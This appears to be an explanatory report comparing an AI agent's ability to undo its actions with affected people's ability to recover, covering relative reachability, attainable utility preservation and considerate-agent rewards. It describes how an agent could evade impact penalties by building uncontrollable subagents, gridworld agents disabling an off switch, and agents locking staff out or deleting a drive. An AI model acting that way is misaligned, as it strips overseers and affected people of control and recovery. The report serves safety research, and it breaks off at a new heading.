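# Reversible for the AI Agent, Recoverable for the People Affected

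## What it means to undo a change, and who can do it

An AI agent is a software system that acts towards a goal on someone's behalf, for instance by editing files, sending messages or placing orders. Agents make mistakes, so designers and safety researchers want to know in advance which actions someone could undo. An action is usually called reversible if the system it changed can return to its earlier state.

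That definition doesn't specify who returns the system to its earlier state. Agent reversibility is the acting agent's ability to do so. Human recoverability is the ability of the people affected to correct or undo an outcome, or obtain restoration, given their means, knowledge, authority and time. The people affected are everyone whose situation the action changes, including people who have never used the agent. The overseer, the person with authority to instruct, stop or modify the agent, may or may not be one of them.

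Often the AI agent's ability to reverse a change and the affected people's ability to recover from it are both present or both missing. When only the agent's ability is present, a safety check that measures only that ability can approve an action people can't recover from.

### States, actions and policies

Most formal work on reversibility uses the vocabulary of the Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of decisions made one step at a time. A state is a complete description of the situation at one moment, including which records sit in which folder, who has a password, and whether the vase on the table is whole. An action leads from one state to the next, sometimes partly by chance. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state.

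Discounting makes something count for less the later it arrives. It multiplies the value by a number between 0 and 1 for each step of waiting. If that number is 0.95, something worth 1 now is worth 0.95 when it is one step away, about 0.60 at ten steps, and less than 0.01 at a hundred.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, combined these pieces into a measure of how easily an agent can get from one state to another. Their concern was side effects, the changes an agent causes that its task did not call for, such as breaking a vase that stands on the shortest path across a room. They define the reachability of state y from state x as

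R(x; y) = max over π of E[γᵣᴺ]

Here π is a policy, N is the number of steps that policy takes to get from x to y, and γᵣ is the discount factor. E is the expected value, or the average over chance outcomes, and "max over π" selects the policy for which this average is highest. If a policy never reaches y, N is infinite and the contribution is zero. If the system is already in y, the value is 1. R therefore rises as the best policy becomes more likely to reach y or takes fewer steps to get there. When γᵣ is exactly 1, speed no longer matters, and R is the highest probability of ever reaching y under any policy.

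We compute R one step at a time. Its value from x is γᵣ times the average value of the states that the best next action leads to. R is zero for the broken vase because nothing the robot can do will mend it. It is also zero for the eggs in an omelette, so a ban on making the starting state unreachable would rule out omelettes. Krakovna and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty from the agent's reward instead. Much of their paper concerns the choice of baseline, the state against which to compare the agent's effects.

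The formula takes the maximum over the agent's policies, so R depends only on routes that the agent itself can take. The best of these routes determines R, whether or not the agent would take it.

Definitions centred on the agent are still in use. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark for systems that learn without anyone resetting their environment between attempts, classes a state as irreversible when no sequence of admissible actions leads back to the start. *Learning to Undo* (2025) is more empirical. After each action, it records a 1 if the system returns to the earlier state within K steps and a 0 if not, and it keeps a running average. Unlike R, that average reflects the learner's actual behaviour rather than the best it could do, but it still contains no term for what anyone else could repair.

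### The same question asked about people

A counterpart for the affected people needs the same ingredients with different owners. Write

H(x; y) = E[γᵣᴺ], where the people follow policy h and the agent follows policy g

This notation is specific to this report and is not standard. The policy h ranges only over what the people affected can actually do, not everything a human could conceivably do. A receptionist could in principle learn database administration, for example, but not soon enough to help. The policy g is whatever the agent in fact runs, and there is no maximum over g because the people affected do not get to choose it.

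In an invented example, an agent reorganises a clinic's patient records and removes the staff's editing rights in the process. The agent kept a log and its own rights, so it could restore everything in 2 steps. Without the agent, the staff would need 40 steps to get new accounts from the software supplier and then re-sort the records by hand from a backup. The example sets γᵣ to 0.95 and assumes that both routes are certain to work.

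- For the agent, R = 0.95² ≈ 0.90.
- For the staff alone, H = 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.13.

(With γᵣ = 1 both values would be 1, and the gap would vanish.)

The staff can also ask the agent to put things back. Suppose that asking costs no time and that the agent complies with probability 0.6. Otherwise the staff are on their own. Then

H = 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.13 ≈ 0.59

If a reply took 5 steps and the staff did nothing while they waited, every route would shrink by a further factor of 0.95⁵, and H would drop to about 0.46.

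R stays at 0.90 whether the agent always complies or ignores every request, but H is 0.90 in the first case and 0.13 in the second. R is a reachability score, so it measures what the agent could do and leaves out g, which describes whether the agent will do it. We can call this "willingness" if the word means only what the agent's policy leads to when somebody asks. Research on corrigibility, an AI's property of letting people correct or stop it without manipulating them, is largely about g.

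*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 publicly reported incidents by how the interaction between people and the system broke down. In one incident, ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure, and OpenAI refused to correct or delete it. Because the company that runs the system made this refusal, g in practice has to cover the operator's conduct as well as the software's. In another, Microsoft Copilot attributed to a German journalist the crimes he had reported on, and the claims were removed but came back after three days. Neither R nor H accounts for a correction that does not hold, because N counts steps only until the first arrival in y.

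### What the answer depends on

Automated planning, the branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions leading to a goal, has a definition of reversibility that makes explicit some of what reversibility depends on. *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming* (Faber, Morak and Chrpa, 2021) defines an action as reversible when other actions can restore the original state by undoing its effects. The formal definition depends on which actions are available and on a set S of states. An action is "uniformly S-reversible" if one fixed sequence of available actions, its reverse plan, restores the original state after the action is taken in any state in S where it applies.

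Neither set is tied to a particular person or agent. Reorganising the clinic's records is reversible if the available actions are the agent's commands, but not if they are only the actions the staff have left when they have no supplier to call.

Whether a reverse plan exists also depends on which states are in S. For example, a command might give a nurse editing rights and work whether or not she already had them. Revoking those rights is a good reverse plan if S contains only states in which she had none. If S also contains states in which she already had them, no reverse plan exists, because the command leads to the same result from both kinds of state and a fixed sequence of actions can lead back to only one. Whoever undoes the command then needs a record of whether she had the rights before.

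In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) grade the reversibility of an agent's tool calls for a stated "principal", the actor whose existing authority and recovery tools are under assessment. Exact restoration has three requirements. There must be a full and accessible record of the prior state, the principal must already be able to write that state back without anyone else's intervention, and no outside party may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. The clinic's agent meets the first two requirements, but the staff don't meet the second because they depend on the supplier. If another practice has already downloaded the reorganised records, no principal meets the third.

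People also need to know that something happened and where to complain. Wang and colleagues conclude from their incidents that what a person can know, see, stop and undo depends on how the agent is deployed as well as on the underlying model. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) makes the practical point that a customer should not need access to an employee's agent console to correct a record. In the clinic, a patient whose file has gone astray has fewer rights than the receptionist and probably doesn't know that anyone moved it. "The people" therefore have no single H, because the patient's is lower than the staff's.

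Assigning a cost to each step accounts for the time and money needed to undo an action. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) gives the example of a shopping agent for which every action costs 1 except returning an item, which costs 10. Undoing "add to cart" costs 1. Undoing "place order", so that the item is back in the cart, costs 3 if the seller has not shipped it (cancel, search, add again) and at least 12 if the seller has. The worst-case cost has no upper limit, because the item may become unavailable each time the agent tries to add it, and the agent must then search again.

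They therefore distinguish a weak budget, which covers the cheapest route that might succeed, from a strong budget, which covers the return whatever happens. They suggest asking a human before any action that lacks an acceptable strong budget. R falls between the two because it averages over good and bad luck, and it requires probabilities that their planning models do not contain. However, they assign costs to actions without specifying who bears them. The arithmetic is the same whether the 10 for a return is a courier fee that the retailer absorbs or an afternoon of the user's time.

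The last term, y, is the state that counts as recovered. Planning usually takes this to be the original state. Human-computer interaction, the field that studies how people use computers, has long started from the user's goal instead. *Human-Computer Interaction*, a standard textbook by Dix, Finlay and colleagues, defines recoverability as the ability to "reach a desired goal after recognition of some error in previous interaction". That goal need not be the original state. The textbook distinguishes backward recovery, which undoes the effects and returns the user to where they were, from forward recovery, which accepts the present state and works from there towards what the user wants. For example, only forward recovery is possible after someone sneezes on a house of cards. The textbook adds that when the system carries out the recovery, software engineering considers only the system's functionality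 and not the user's intent.

Suppose a nurse in the clinic has entered a new allergy since the reorganisation. Restoring yesterday's snapshot would return the records exactly to their original state, but it would also delete the allergy entry. The staff want the old layout plus everything entered since, which is a different y with its own R and H. Some effects lie outside any snapshot. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026), which examines ways of undoing changes to an agent itself, notes that none of them can reverse what the change already did to users. For such harm, the legal remedy may be an equivalent, such as money.

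Dix and colleagues also state a principle of commensurate effort, which says that an effect that is hard to undo should have been hard to produce. Agents can violate this principle, since one short instruction can set off a change that takes a person 40 steps to repair. In *Alas I am Undone*, Dix, Mancini and Levialdi (1996) argue that an undo button that works 99% of the time encourages people to take risks they would otherwise have avoided, so some unrecoverable errors happen only because undo exists. Their example was Microsoft Word 5.1, in which switching to outline view silently disabled undo. They base the argument on worked scenarios rather than counts of errors, but it gives some reason not to treat a score of 0.90 as nearly as good as 1.

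### Four combinations

If we set a minimum level of ability that counts as "can undo", there are four cases: the agent and the affected people can both undo the change, only the agent can, only the people can, or neither can.

| | The people can undo it | The people cannot undo it |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent can undo it** | An agent renames a file in a shared folder. Either side can change the name back. | An agent encrypts the family photographs to protect them and keeps the only copy of the key. |
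| **The agent cannot undo it** | A robot vacuum cleaner pushes a toy under a sofa too low for it to follow. A parent fetches the toy with a broom. | An agent wipes a disk that had no backup. |

A check based on R alone approves the top row and blocks the bottom row, and makes two mistakes. It blocks the vacuum cleaner over a mishap a parent can fix in ten seconds, which is a nuisance. It also approves the encryption, which leaves the family's photographs entirely dependent on what the agent does next.

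The clinic example shows how a case can move between cells. With the threshold at 0.5, the agent can undo the reorganisation but the staff alone (0.13) cannot. When the agent complies with 60% of requests, the staff's value rises to 0.59 and the case moves to the top-left cell, even though the records have not changed.

Real examples of the bottom right are easy to find. Wang and colleagues classify 42 of their 695 incidents as having "no effective repair". These incidents come from public repositories, which collect what people report, so the figures don't show how often this happens. In one of the 42, Google's Antigravity agent was clearing the cache of a single project and deleted the user's entire drive partition. The command it ran bypasses the recycle bin, and attempts at recovery largely failed.

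In another incident, an agent exploring a booking system removed a stranger from a waitlist. When asked to undo this, it reported that it could not restore the person's place. A manager with access to the system might have been able to, in which case the incident would belong at the bottom left. But it would belong there only for someone who knows that the place is gone and whom to ask. The stranger had no connection with the agent or its user.

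## The case for judging reversibility by the agent's own abilities

Calculating H for the clinic required knowing what the receptionist can do, how long the software supplier takes, and how often the agent complies with a request. Designers rarely know these things. Calculating R requires knowing only the agent's own actions and their effects. This helps explain why the best-known penalties for side effects measure what the agent can still do, even though people suffer the damage.

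The researcher Alexander Turner, who helped develop one of these penalties, defended the choice on the podcast AXRP. The host, Daniel Filan, had objected that a broken vase is bad because its owner can no longer put it on the table, whatever the robot can or can't do. Turner replied that the actions open to a human are hard to quantify and that he didn't know how to solve the problems this raises. He also argued that people's losses are limited if they can still correct the robot and it can still do the right thing.

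In the clinic example, H is at least as high as R if the staff know what to ask for and the agent always complies at once. An agent that keeps its own R high then also keeps the staff's H high, so nobody has to model the receptionist.

Even if an agent doesn't obey people, its abilities overlap with theirs. Once a vase is broken, neither the robot nor its owner can put flowers in it. Turner's intuition was that the ability to do one thing usually goes with the ability to do others, so an agent that protects its ability to pursue many arbitrary goals should also protect its ability to pursue whichever goal people turn out to have. He admitted that when he wrote his first paper on the subject in 2019, he couldn't explain formally why this should work.

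An agent can also estimate its abilities from experience. In the experiments that Krakovna and colleagues ran, the agent began by treating every state as unreachable from every other. Each time it moved from one state to another, it recorded a route from everywhere that led to the old state to everywhere it could get to from the new one. (It did have help, since a perfect simulator worked out what would have happened if it had done nothing.)

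### Relative reachability

Those experiments tested relative reachability, a method that subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward at every step:

r − β × d(s; s′)

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the state the agent has brought about, and s′ is the baseline. The function d measures how far s has departed from s′, and β sets how heavily that departure is penalized. A suitable β deters the robot from smashing the vase but still allows it to make the omelette, because the reward for the omelette is large.

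The simplest choice for d is 1 − R(s; s′), the unreachability of the baseline. This penalty reaches its maximum of 1 once the agent has made a return impossible, so breaking a hundred vases is penalized no more than breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues showed a consequence of this in a gridworld, a small simulated floor plan on which the agent moves from square to square. A box blocks the way to the goal. On the shortest path, the agent pushes the box down into a corner, where it stays permanently. On a slightly longer path, the agent pushes it to the right and could still move it later. Either way, the agent ends up on the far side of the box and can't recreate the starting position, so both paths get a penalty of 1, and the agent took the shorter one.

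Relative reachability compares the agent's access to all states instead of its access to one:

d_RR(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; z) − R(s; z), 0)

For every state z in the set S of all states, the formula takes the reachability of z from the baseline and subtracts its reachability from the present state. It counts a gain as zero and averages the losses. Once the box is in the corner, the agent can't reach any state in which the box is somewhere else, so pushing it there now brings a larger penalty. With this penalty, the agent pushed the box to the right.

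Choosing the baseline was harder. The agent's starting state, which seems a natural choice, can lead the agent to interfere with events it didn't cause, as the sushi gridworld showed. In this gridworld, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, who eats it when it reaches the end. The agent has to get to a goal square, and touching the dish makes the trip neither faster nor slower. With the starting state as baseline, relative reachability made the agent take the dish off the belt. Once the person has eaten the sushi, the agent can't reach any state with the sushi intact, and relative reachability penalizes it for that loss even though it didn't cause it.

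An agent with no penalty left the dish alone most of the time, so the safety measure caused this harm. Plain unreachability avoided it only because the agent could never recreate the exact starting state and so received the full penalty whatever it did. Krakovna later described this to AXRP as an artefact of the gridworld.

The inaction baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. It removes the incentive to take the food, because the person eats the sushi in that world too. But this baseline caused a different problem in a world where the belt carries a vase towards its destruction and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The agent rescued the vase, collected the reward, and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, and an intact vase therefore departs from the baseline. Krakovna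 and colleagues call this offsetting.

To prevent this, they used a stepwise inaction baseline, which Turner's work had introduced. The baseline is what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action, so after the rescue it includes an intact vase. Comparing only the immediate results would miss delayed effects, such as a vase breaking five steps after the agent puts it on a belt. The method therefore also compares what would follow, with and without the latest action, if the agent did nothing from then on.

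The table gives the results for relative reachability when it counts only losses.

| | Starting-state baseline | Inaction baseline | Stepwise inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sushi** | Takes the person's food | Leaves it | Leaves it |
| **Vase on a belt** | Rescues the vase | Rescues it, then puts it back (with discounting) | Rescues the vase |
| **Box** | Keeps the box movable | Keeps the box movable | Keeps the box movable |
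| **Off switch** | Leaves the switch working | Disables the switch | No result |

In the off-switch world, someone turns the agent off before it reaches its goal unless it disables the switch. An agent that does nothing gets turned off, so disabling the switch loses it no options compared with the inaction baseline, and a penalty on lost options doesn't deter it. Agents that were also penalized for gaining options left the switch alone.

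These experiments, from 2018 and 2019, used tiny worlds. The researchers acknowledged that the exact method is impractical for anything larger, because it requires computing how reachable every state is from every other. They also pointed out that "doing nothing" can be a poor baseline. If an agent driving on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes, so an agent judged against that outcome is not penalized for spilling coffee in the car.

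### What happens as the agent grows more capable

If an agent gains a new action and the rest of the world stays the same, it can still follow every policy it had before by never using that action. R is the maximum over the available policies, and a maximum can't fall when policies are added. The unreachability penalty for a given change, 1 − R, therefore never rises as the agent becomes more capable, and it may fall substantially.

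Suppose the clinic's agent had kept no log and had no means of restoring the records. Its R would be 0, and the penalty for reorganising them would be 1. With the log, its R is 0.90 and the penalty is about 0.10. For the staff acting alone, R is 0.13 in both cases, so the log helps them only if the agent uses it on their behalf.

Relative reachability is the difference between two reachabilities, and a new ability can raise either one. Suppose an agent permanently deletes a locked archive that it can't open. States in which the archive is open add nothing to the penalty, because the agent couldn't have reached them anyway. If the agent had the password, it would lose access to those states too, and the penalty would be higher. The archive's owner could open it all along, so the penalty for the agent without the password leaves out part of the owner's loss.

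There is still a ceiling on the penalty, and the ceiling comes down as the agent becomes better at undoing things. One way for the agent to reach any state z is to return to the baseline first and carry on from there. It follows that

R(s; z) ≥ R(s; s′) × R(s′; z)

The loss for each state is then at most 1 − R(s; s′), the plain unreachability penalty, so the average loss, d_RR, never exceeds that penalty. In the clinic, d_RR can't be more than about 0.10, however many options the staff have lost. Without discounting, it is zero whenever the agent can still reach with certainty every state it could reach before.

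A world with four states shows how far apart the two perspectives can be. A box of documents is on a table, on a shelf, on the floor or in a cellar. From the table, a robot or the people in the house can get the box into any of the four places, since there is a chute to the cellar. The robot drops it down the chute. Only the robot has a key to the cellar, so it can still put the box anywhere, while the people can do nothing but leave it where it is. With no discounting,

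- by the robot's abilities, d_RR = (0 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0
- by the people's abilities, d_RR = (1 + 1 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 0.75

Discounting barely helps. With γᵣ at 0.95 and one step for each move, the robot's score is about 0.01 and the people's loss is about 0.73. The people's undiscounted loss falls from 0.75 to 0.30 if the robot fetches the box on request with probability 0.6, and to zero if it always does. Turner's defence is sound if the robot always complies, but the robot's own undiscounted score is 0 in every case, so we can't use it to tell which case we are in.

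### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli proposed a broader penalty, attainable utility preservation or AUP. It replaces states with goals. The designer picks a set of auxiliary reward functions, which are stand-ins for things the agent might have to do one day, and penalises the agent for changing how well it could do on each. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, set the method out as follows, with r again for the task reward:

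Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, a₀)|

r_AUP(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

Qᵢ(s, a) is the most auxiliary reward i the agent could expect to collect if it took action a in state s and then pursued only i. The action a₀ is usually doing nothing. Scale(s) is the sum of Qᵢ(s, a₀) over all the auxiliary rewards, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The first experiments used random auxiliary rewards, and Turner told AXRP that a single auxiliary reward was enough for good results in later, larger environments.

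The vertical bars mean that gains count as well as losses. This matters for people because one way to gain ability is to take it from somebody else. Turner built a general defence on this point with his catastrophic convergence conjecture, which is that when an AI's goal differs from ours, the best way to pursue it tends to be catastrophic for us because it involves gaining power (the ability to achieve a wide range of goals). If so, an agent that is penalised for every gain in power has little reason to cause a catastrophe. Such an agent making paperclips would improve its production a little but wouldn't build hundreds of factories or copy itself. People would keep their abilities even though nobody had told the agent who they were or what they wanted.

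Turner made this argument for the idea of penalising power and did not claim that any existing formula captured it. His argument also concerns only catastrophes. One objector imagined a health assistant whose score is highest when its user is dead, because a dead user can't fall ill. Killing the user wouldn't make the assistant more powerful. Turner agreed that an agent might still do bad things of this sort, but they weren't catastrophes in his sense, even though the user can't recover from death.

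An agent that was already powerful before it acted poses a different problem. Suppose a clinic's agent has five auxiliary goals, each worth up to 10, and the staff override half of what it does. If it does nothing for now, it can attain 5 on each goal. If it locks the staff out, it can attain 10. The penalty is 5 × |10 − 5| = 25 and the scale is also 25, so the ratio is 1. With a reasonably large λ, that should be enough to prevent the lockout.

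In a second case, the agent has administrator rights that let it overwrite any change the staff make before the change takes effect, but so far it has chosen not to. It can attain 10 on every goal whether or not it locks the staff out, so the penalty for locking them out is 0. The staff would lose everything the agent had been leaving to them, as in the first case, but the agent's attainable scores would not rise.

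Turner answered a related worry by saying that the danger lies in a change in who has power, so an agent that already has a lot of power and hasn't yet done anything catastrophic doesn't make matters worse by continuing to exist. That is reasonable if the penalty applied while the agent was gaining its power. But operators commonly give an agent broad access on the first day, and a penalty on the agent's own actions doesn't cover that.

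The method also holds back well-meaning agents along with dangerous ones, as Turner acknowledged, because it keeps any agent from gaining much power. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes the same trade-off for capability limits in general, which can reduce the risk from a badly specified reward but also reduce the value the system can produce.

By the time of his AXRP interview, Turner had become less hopeful about using AUP to contain very capable systems. He expected competing firms to keep raising the amount of impact they allowed, and he was inclined to doubt there was a clean way to stop an agent from wanting power while it maximises a reward. He also agreed with Filan that AUP assumes people have some ability to correct the agent. An agent nobody can correct would keep doing a modest version of the wrong thing indefinitely.

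### How much the agent must know about people

Stuart Armstrong (2019) raised an early objection, in *Reversible changes*, to the claim that these penalties need no information about human goals. In his example, a robot can take a short cut through a shallow pool if it kicks a bucket of water into the pool on the way. How reversible this same physical event is depends on what people care about. If they only want a bucketful of water, someone can refill the bucket. If an industrial process needs that exact balance of salts, undoing the kick is difficult. If the water is the last bathwater of somebody's late husband, it can't be recovered.

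Turner replied that the robot can walk round the bucket without real risk. Armstrong objected that almost every action does irreparable harm according to some possible goal, so an agent that avoided all such actions would do nothing. The robot has to be willing to kick the bucket when people don't care about the contents and have something to gain, and both conditions concern what people value.

Krakovna agreed with Armstrong on the main point. She suggested giving more weight to the states or goals that matter to people, with weights that the agent might infer from how people have arranged their surroundings. In her view, an impact measure may use some information about preferences as long as it needs less than learning human values in full. Armstrong agreed, and Krakovna later told AXRP that a measure that is both useful and free of human values is probably impossible. The remaining advantage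 is that the agent needs less information about people, which is still useful.

However, choosing weights would still leave open whose abilities to measure. In the four-state example, the robot's penalty would stay at zero however heavily we weighted the shelf and the table, because the robot can still put the box on either.

### The subagent objection

Armstrong also found that an agent can get around these penalties, whatever its values, by building a subagent, a second agent whose abilities the formula doesn't measure.

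One of his examples has a blue button, which the agent has to reach, and a red button, which defines a single auxiliary goal. The agent starts eight moves from the red button and is penalized whenever it becomes better able to reach it than it would have been by doing nothing. The short route to the blue button passes close to the red one, so the agent must take a 28-move detour to avoid the penalty. But it can also build a subagent from nearby parts. The subagent reaches the blue button in 9 moves by the short route, and the agent is not penalized because it stays eight moves from the red button. This is faster than the detour if building the subagent takes fewer than 19 moves. If it takes five moves and the discount factor is 0.95, the discounted reward is about 0.49, compared with 0.24 for the detour.

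If the agent could send the subagent to the red button, the agent itself would be better able to reach the button and would incur the penalty. The loophole therefore favours creating subagents that even the agent can't control, and other people would probably struggle to correct them too.

The loophole is wider with the stepwise inaction baseline, because the penalty is zero at every step where the agent does nothing. The agent builds the subagent without changing its own distance from the red button, then stays idle permanently, and from then on the penalty doesn't constrain the subagent.

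Relative reachability fared better in Armstrong's analysis, provided it used the ordinary inaction baseline. A penalty on losses still requires the subagent to leave the original agent able to reach the states it could reach before. The penalty therefore keeps working as designed, but it protects the original agent's options, and the people nearby may have lost theirs.

Turner accepted that an agent can act so that the formula no longer measures its real power, and he called this the main open problem in measuring impact. He thought the fault lay in the formula rather than the concept. If an agent sets up a subagent that will fill the world with paperclips, the agent has become better able to get paperclips made, and a correct measure of power would count that. Another reply was that building a powerful subagent might reduce how well the agent could do on its auxiliary goals, so the penalty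 would discourage building it. Armstrong answered that a clever enough agent would design the subagent to cancel out any such change.

To repair the formula by adding the subagent's abilities, someone would first have to define a subagent. Armstrong pointed out that a boulder rolling down the short corridor could also press the blue button, and it makes no sense to ask what the boulder could have done if it had wanted to. He argued from hand-built examples and mathematics, and didn't show a trained agent discovering the trick. His argument still applies to any measure tied to one particular actor, because such a measure doesn't count whatever that actor passes to another.

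### Future tasks

In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) tried to derive a penalty from a reason for caring about side effects, which is that we may want the agent to do something else in the same environment later. An agent that breaks a vase today can't put flowers in it tomorrow. They therefore gave the agent an extra reward for its ability to complete a range of possible future tasks, where each task is to reach some goal state.

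On its own this reward brings back the sushi problem, and the paper used it to give the first formal definition of interference in this line of work. Take away the task reward and leave only the extra reward. If some policy now earns more than the baseline policy, the agent has an incentive to interfere. In the simplest example, doing nothing leads from state 0 to state 1, with no way back, while a different action keeps the world in state 0. The agent will prefer to interfere whenever

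F(0) > (1 − γ) × F(1)

where F is the probability of each future task. With γ at 0.99, a chance of about 1% that someone will later want state 0 is enough.

The remedy is an imaginary reference agent that has followed the baseline policy up to now. Both agents pursue the future goal, and ours gets its reward only once both have reached it. If ours needs n steps and the reference agent needs m, the reward in a deterministic world is the smaller of γⁿ and γᵐ. In the sushi world, the reference agent let the person eat, so it can never complete a task that involves the dish, and our agent gains nothing by saving it. The paper proves that this removes the incentive to interfere in any deterministic world, where the method gives the same incentives as relative reachability. Chance events are still a problem. If a person has a 10% chance of coming in to eat, the agent should leave the food alone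 whether or not they come, but Krakovna told AXRP that she had no satisfying way to define the right comparison.

The paper also criticizes the stepwise baseline. Suppose an agent opens the door of a house to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. Once the door is open, the vase would break if the agent did nothing, so the stepwise baseline gives the agent no reason to close the door. Comparing outcomes with the start of the episode does give it a reason. Krakovna told AXRP that she had changed her mind and now thought that some offsetting was good and that the task reward should deal with the bad kind, though she wasn't sure how to write such a reward for a task as open-ended as curing cancer.

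In the 2020 gridworld tests, an exact version of the method avoided both interference and side effects wherever the researchers could run it, but it ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes. A small neural network that approximated the method could handle that puzzle but still caused an average of 1.04 side effects per attempt, compared with 3 for an agent with no extra reward.

The justification for the method refers to what *we* may want later, but the calculation measures what the agent could achieve. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) criticizes both future tasks and AUP because the options they protect are the agent's own. The agent's options and people's options are the same if people get everything done through the agent. In the house with the locked cellar, the robot could complete any future task that involves moving the box, so it would lose no reward for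 putting the box where its owners can't get it.

### Tests on newer agents

Work on these penalties has continued, though mostly not with language-model agents. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise inaction baseline in a penalty on harmful changes, which the agent estimates by imagining an action's consequences before taking it. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly studied language-model agents' unrequested changes at the evaluation stage, for instance by having a second model simulate the tools so that risky actions have no real consequences.

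AUP requires the best attainable value for every auxiliary goal, which nobody can compute for an agent that writes software or sends email. Overman and Bayati add that AUP has no principled way to choose λ and no guarantee about how often harm will occur. Their method keeps the form of Turner's penalty but replaces each Qᵢ with a score from an overseer, which may be a smaller model, a simple rule or any other source of a number. The penalty for an action increases as its scores get further from those of a cautious default, such as doing nothing.

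They also adjust λ as the agent works:

λ (next) = λ + η × (loss − α)

Here α is the rate of harm the user will tolerate and η sets the size of the adjustment. If α is 5%, an outcome with the maximum loss of 1 raises λ by 0.95η and a harmless one lowers it by 0.05η, so λ holds steady only with about 19 harmless outcomes for each harmful one. In code-editing tests, weaker overseers restrained a stronger agent that was deliberately working against them, and in games the method reduced ethical violations. Rates of harm came close to the chosen targets.

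This is good evidence that a penalty of AUP's general form can work on current systems, but it doesn't support measuring the agent's own abilities, because Overman and Bayati removed those from the formula. The result now depends on what the overseers score, and they can score the loss of a patient's file only if somebody has given them a reason to look for it.

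## The case for preserving what affected people can still do

The robot lost none of its options when it dropped the box into the locked cellar, but the people in the house lost 0.75 on the same scale. In *Be Considerate*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) objected that earlier methods, including relative reachability, AUP and future tasks, consider only the agent's own future abilities. They wanted an agent to consider the future wellbeing and agency of everyone else in its environment, where agency means the ability to pursue one's goals.

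On this view, a permanent change can be harmless, since there is no reason to avoid a side effect that everybody likes.

### A reward for leaving others well placed

Their agent acts alone until it reaches a terminal state, which ends its task. Other people or machines then act in the world as the agent left it. They follow fixed policies, so they don't adapt to the agent or cooperate with it.

The agent uses value functions to assess the world it leaves behind. A value function V gives the total reward someone can expect from a given state onwards. If each step gives a reward of −1 and Ann needs 10 steps to finish her job, her V is −10. The agent doesn't know exactly who will come next or what they will want, so it uses a finite set of possible value functions, with a probability P(V) for each. The set might contain one function per person, several guesses at the same person's function,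 or functions that combine several people's prospects.

Until the task ends, the agent receives α₁ × r₁, where r₁ is its ordinary task reward. On the step that ends the task, it receives

α₁ × r₁ + γ × α₂ × F(s′)

Here s′ is the final state, γ is the discount factor, and F measures how well off that state leaves everyone else. Alamdari and colleagues call α₁ and α₂ "caring coefficients". The agent ignores its effect on others if α₁ is 1 and α₂ is 0, and it ignores its own task if α₁ is 0.

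F resembles H from the clinic example because V depends on what people will actually do. The agent's ability to put things right adds nothing to F, since the agent has finished by then. But H measures the return to a chosen state, whereas V measures how well people can pursue their goals from the new state.

Alamdari and colleagues give several versions of the added reward:

- Expected value: F = Σ P(V) × V(s′), the average over all the possible value functions.
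- Worst case: F = min V(s′), taken over every value function with a probability above zero. This is meant for avoiding rare disasters.
- No negative change: F = Σ P(V) × min(V(s′), V(s₀)), where s₀ is the starting state. The agent loses reward if it leaves people worse off than they were at the start, but gains none for leaving them better off.
- Worst-off actor: each actor i has a separate coefficient αᵢ, and min over i of αᵢ × Σ P(Vᵢⱼ) × Vᵢⱼ(s′) replaces α₂ × F. The inner sum averages over the value functions that actor i might have.

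These versions can give different results. In an invented example, an agent has borrowed a stepladder that Ann and Ben also use. It can leave the ladder in the hall, on the landing, or in the cupboard it came from. The agent assigns a probability of 0.5 to each person's value function.

| Where the ladder ends up | Ann's value | Ben's value | Expected value | Worst case | No negative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
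| Hall | −10 | −30 | −20 | −30 | −25 |
| Landing | −22 | −22 | −22 | −22 | −23.5 |
| Cupboard (start) | −20 | −25 | −22.5 | −25 | −22.5 |

If all three places are equally convenient for the agent, the expected-value reward is highest for the hall, the worst-case reward for the landing, and the no-negative-change reward for the cupboard. With equal coefficients, the worst-off-actor reward is also highest for the landing. It could differ from the worst-case reward if the agent were unsure what Ben wanted, because it averages over Ben's possible goals, while the worst-case reward counts only the least favourable one, however improbable.

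Alamdari and colleagues found a similar pattern in a gridworld where six players share a doll. With the expected-value reward, the best policy left the doll close to most of the players. With the worst-case reward, it left the doll where the player furthest away had as short a walk as possible. With the no-negative-change reward, it left the doll where it was, because moving it would have made things worse for one player.

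The no-negative-change reward still allows an agent to cause harm and then do just enough good to balance it, as Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the agent loses Ann's torch, which means she needs 6 more steps, and then fetches her paint, which saves her 6. Her value is back where it started, so the agent gets no penalty, although she still has no torch. If a value function combines several people, one person's gain can also hide another's loss. Ann's and Ben's values add up to −45 with the ladder in the cupboard and −40 with it in the hall. An agent that used only this total would get no penalty for moving the ladder to the hall, even though Ben would then need 5 more steps.

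Since the added reward arrives only when the task ends, an agent may do better by never finishing if that reward would be bad. Alamdari and colleagues prove that this can't happen with the expected-value reward if there is no discounting, every step carries a penalty, and some policy is certain to finish from any state. Under those conditions, an agent that never finishes accumulates an infinite penalty, which is worse than the finite penalty for finishing.

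### Who can use the key

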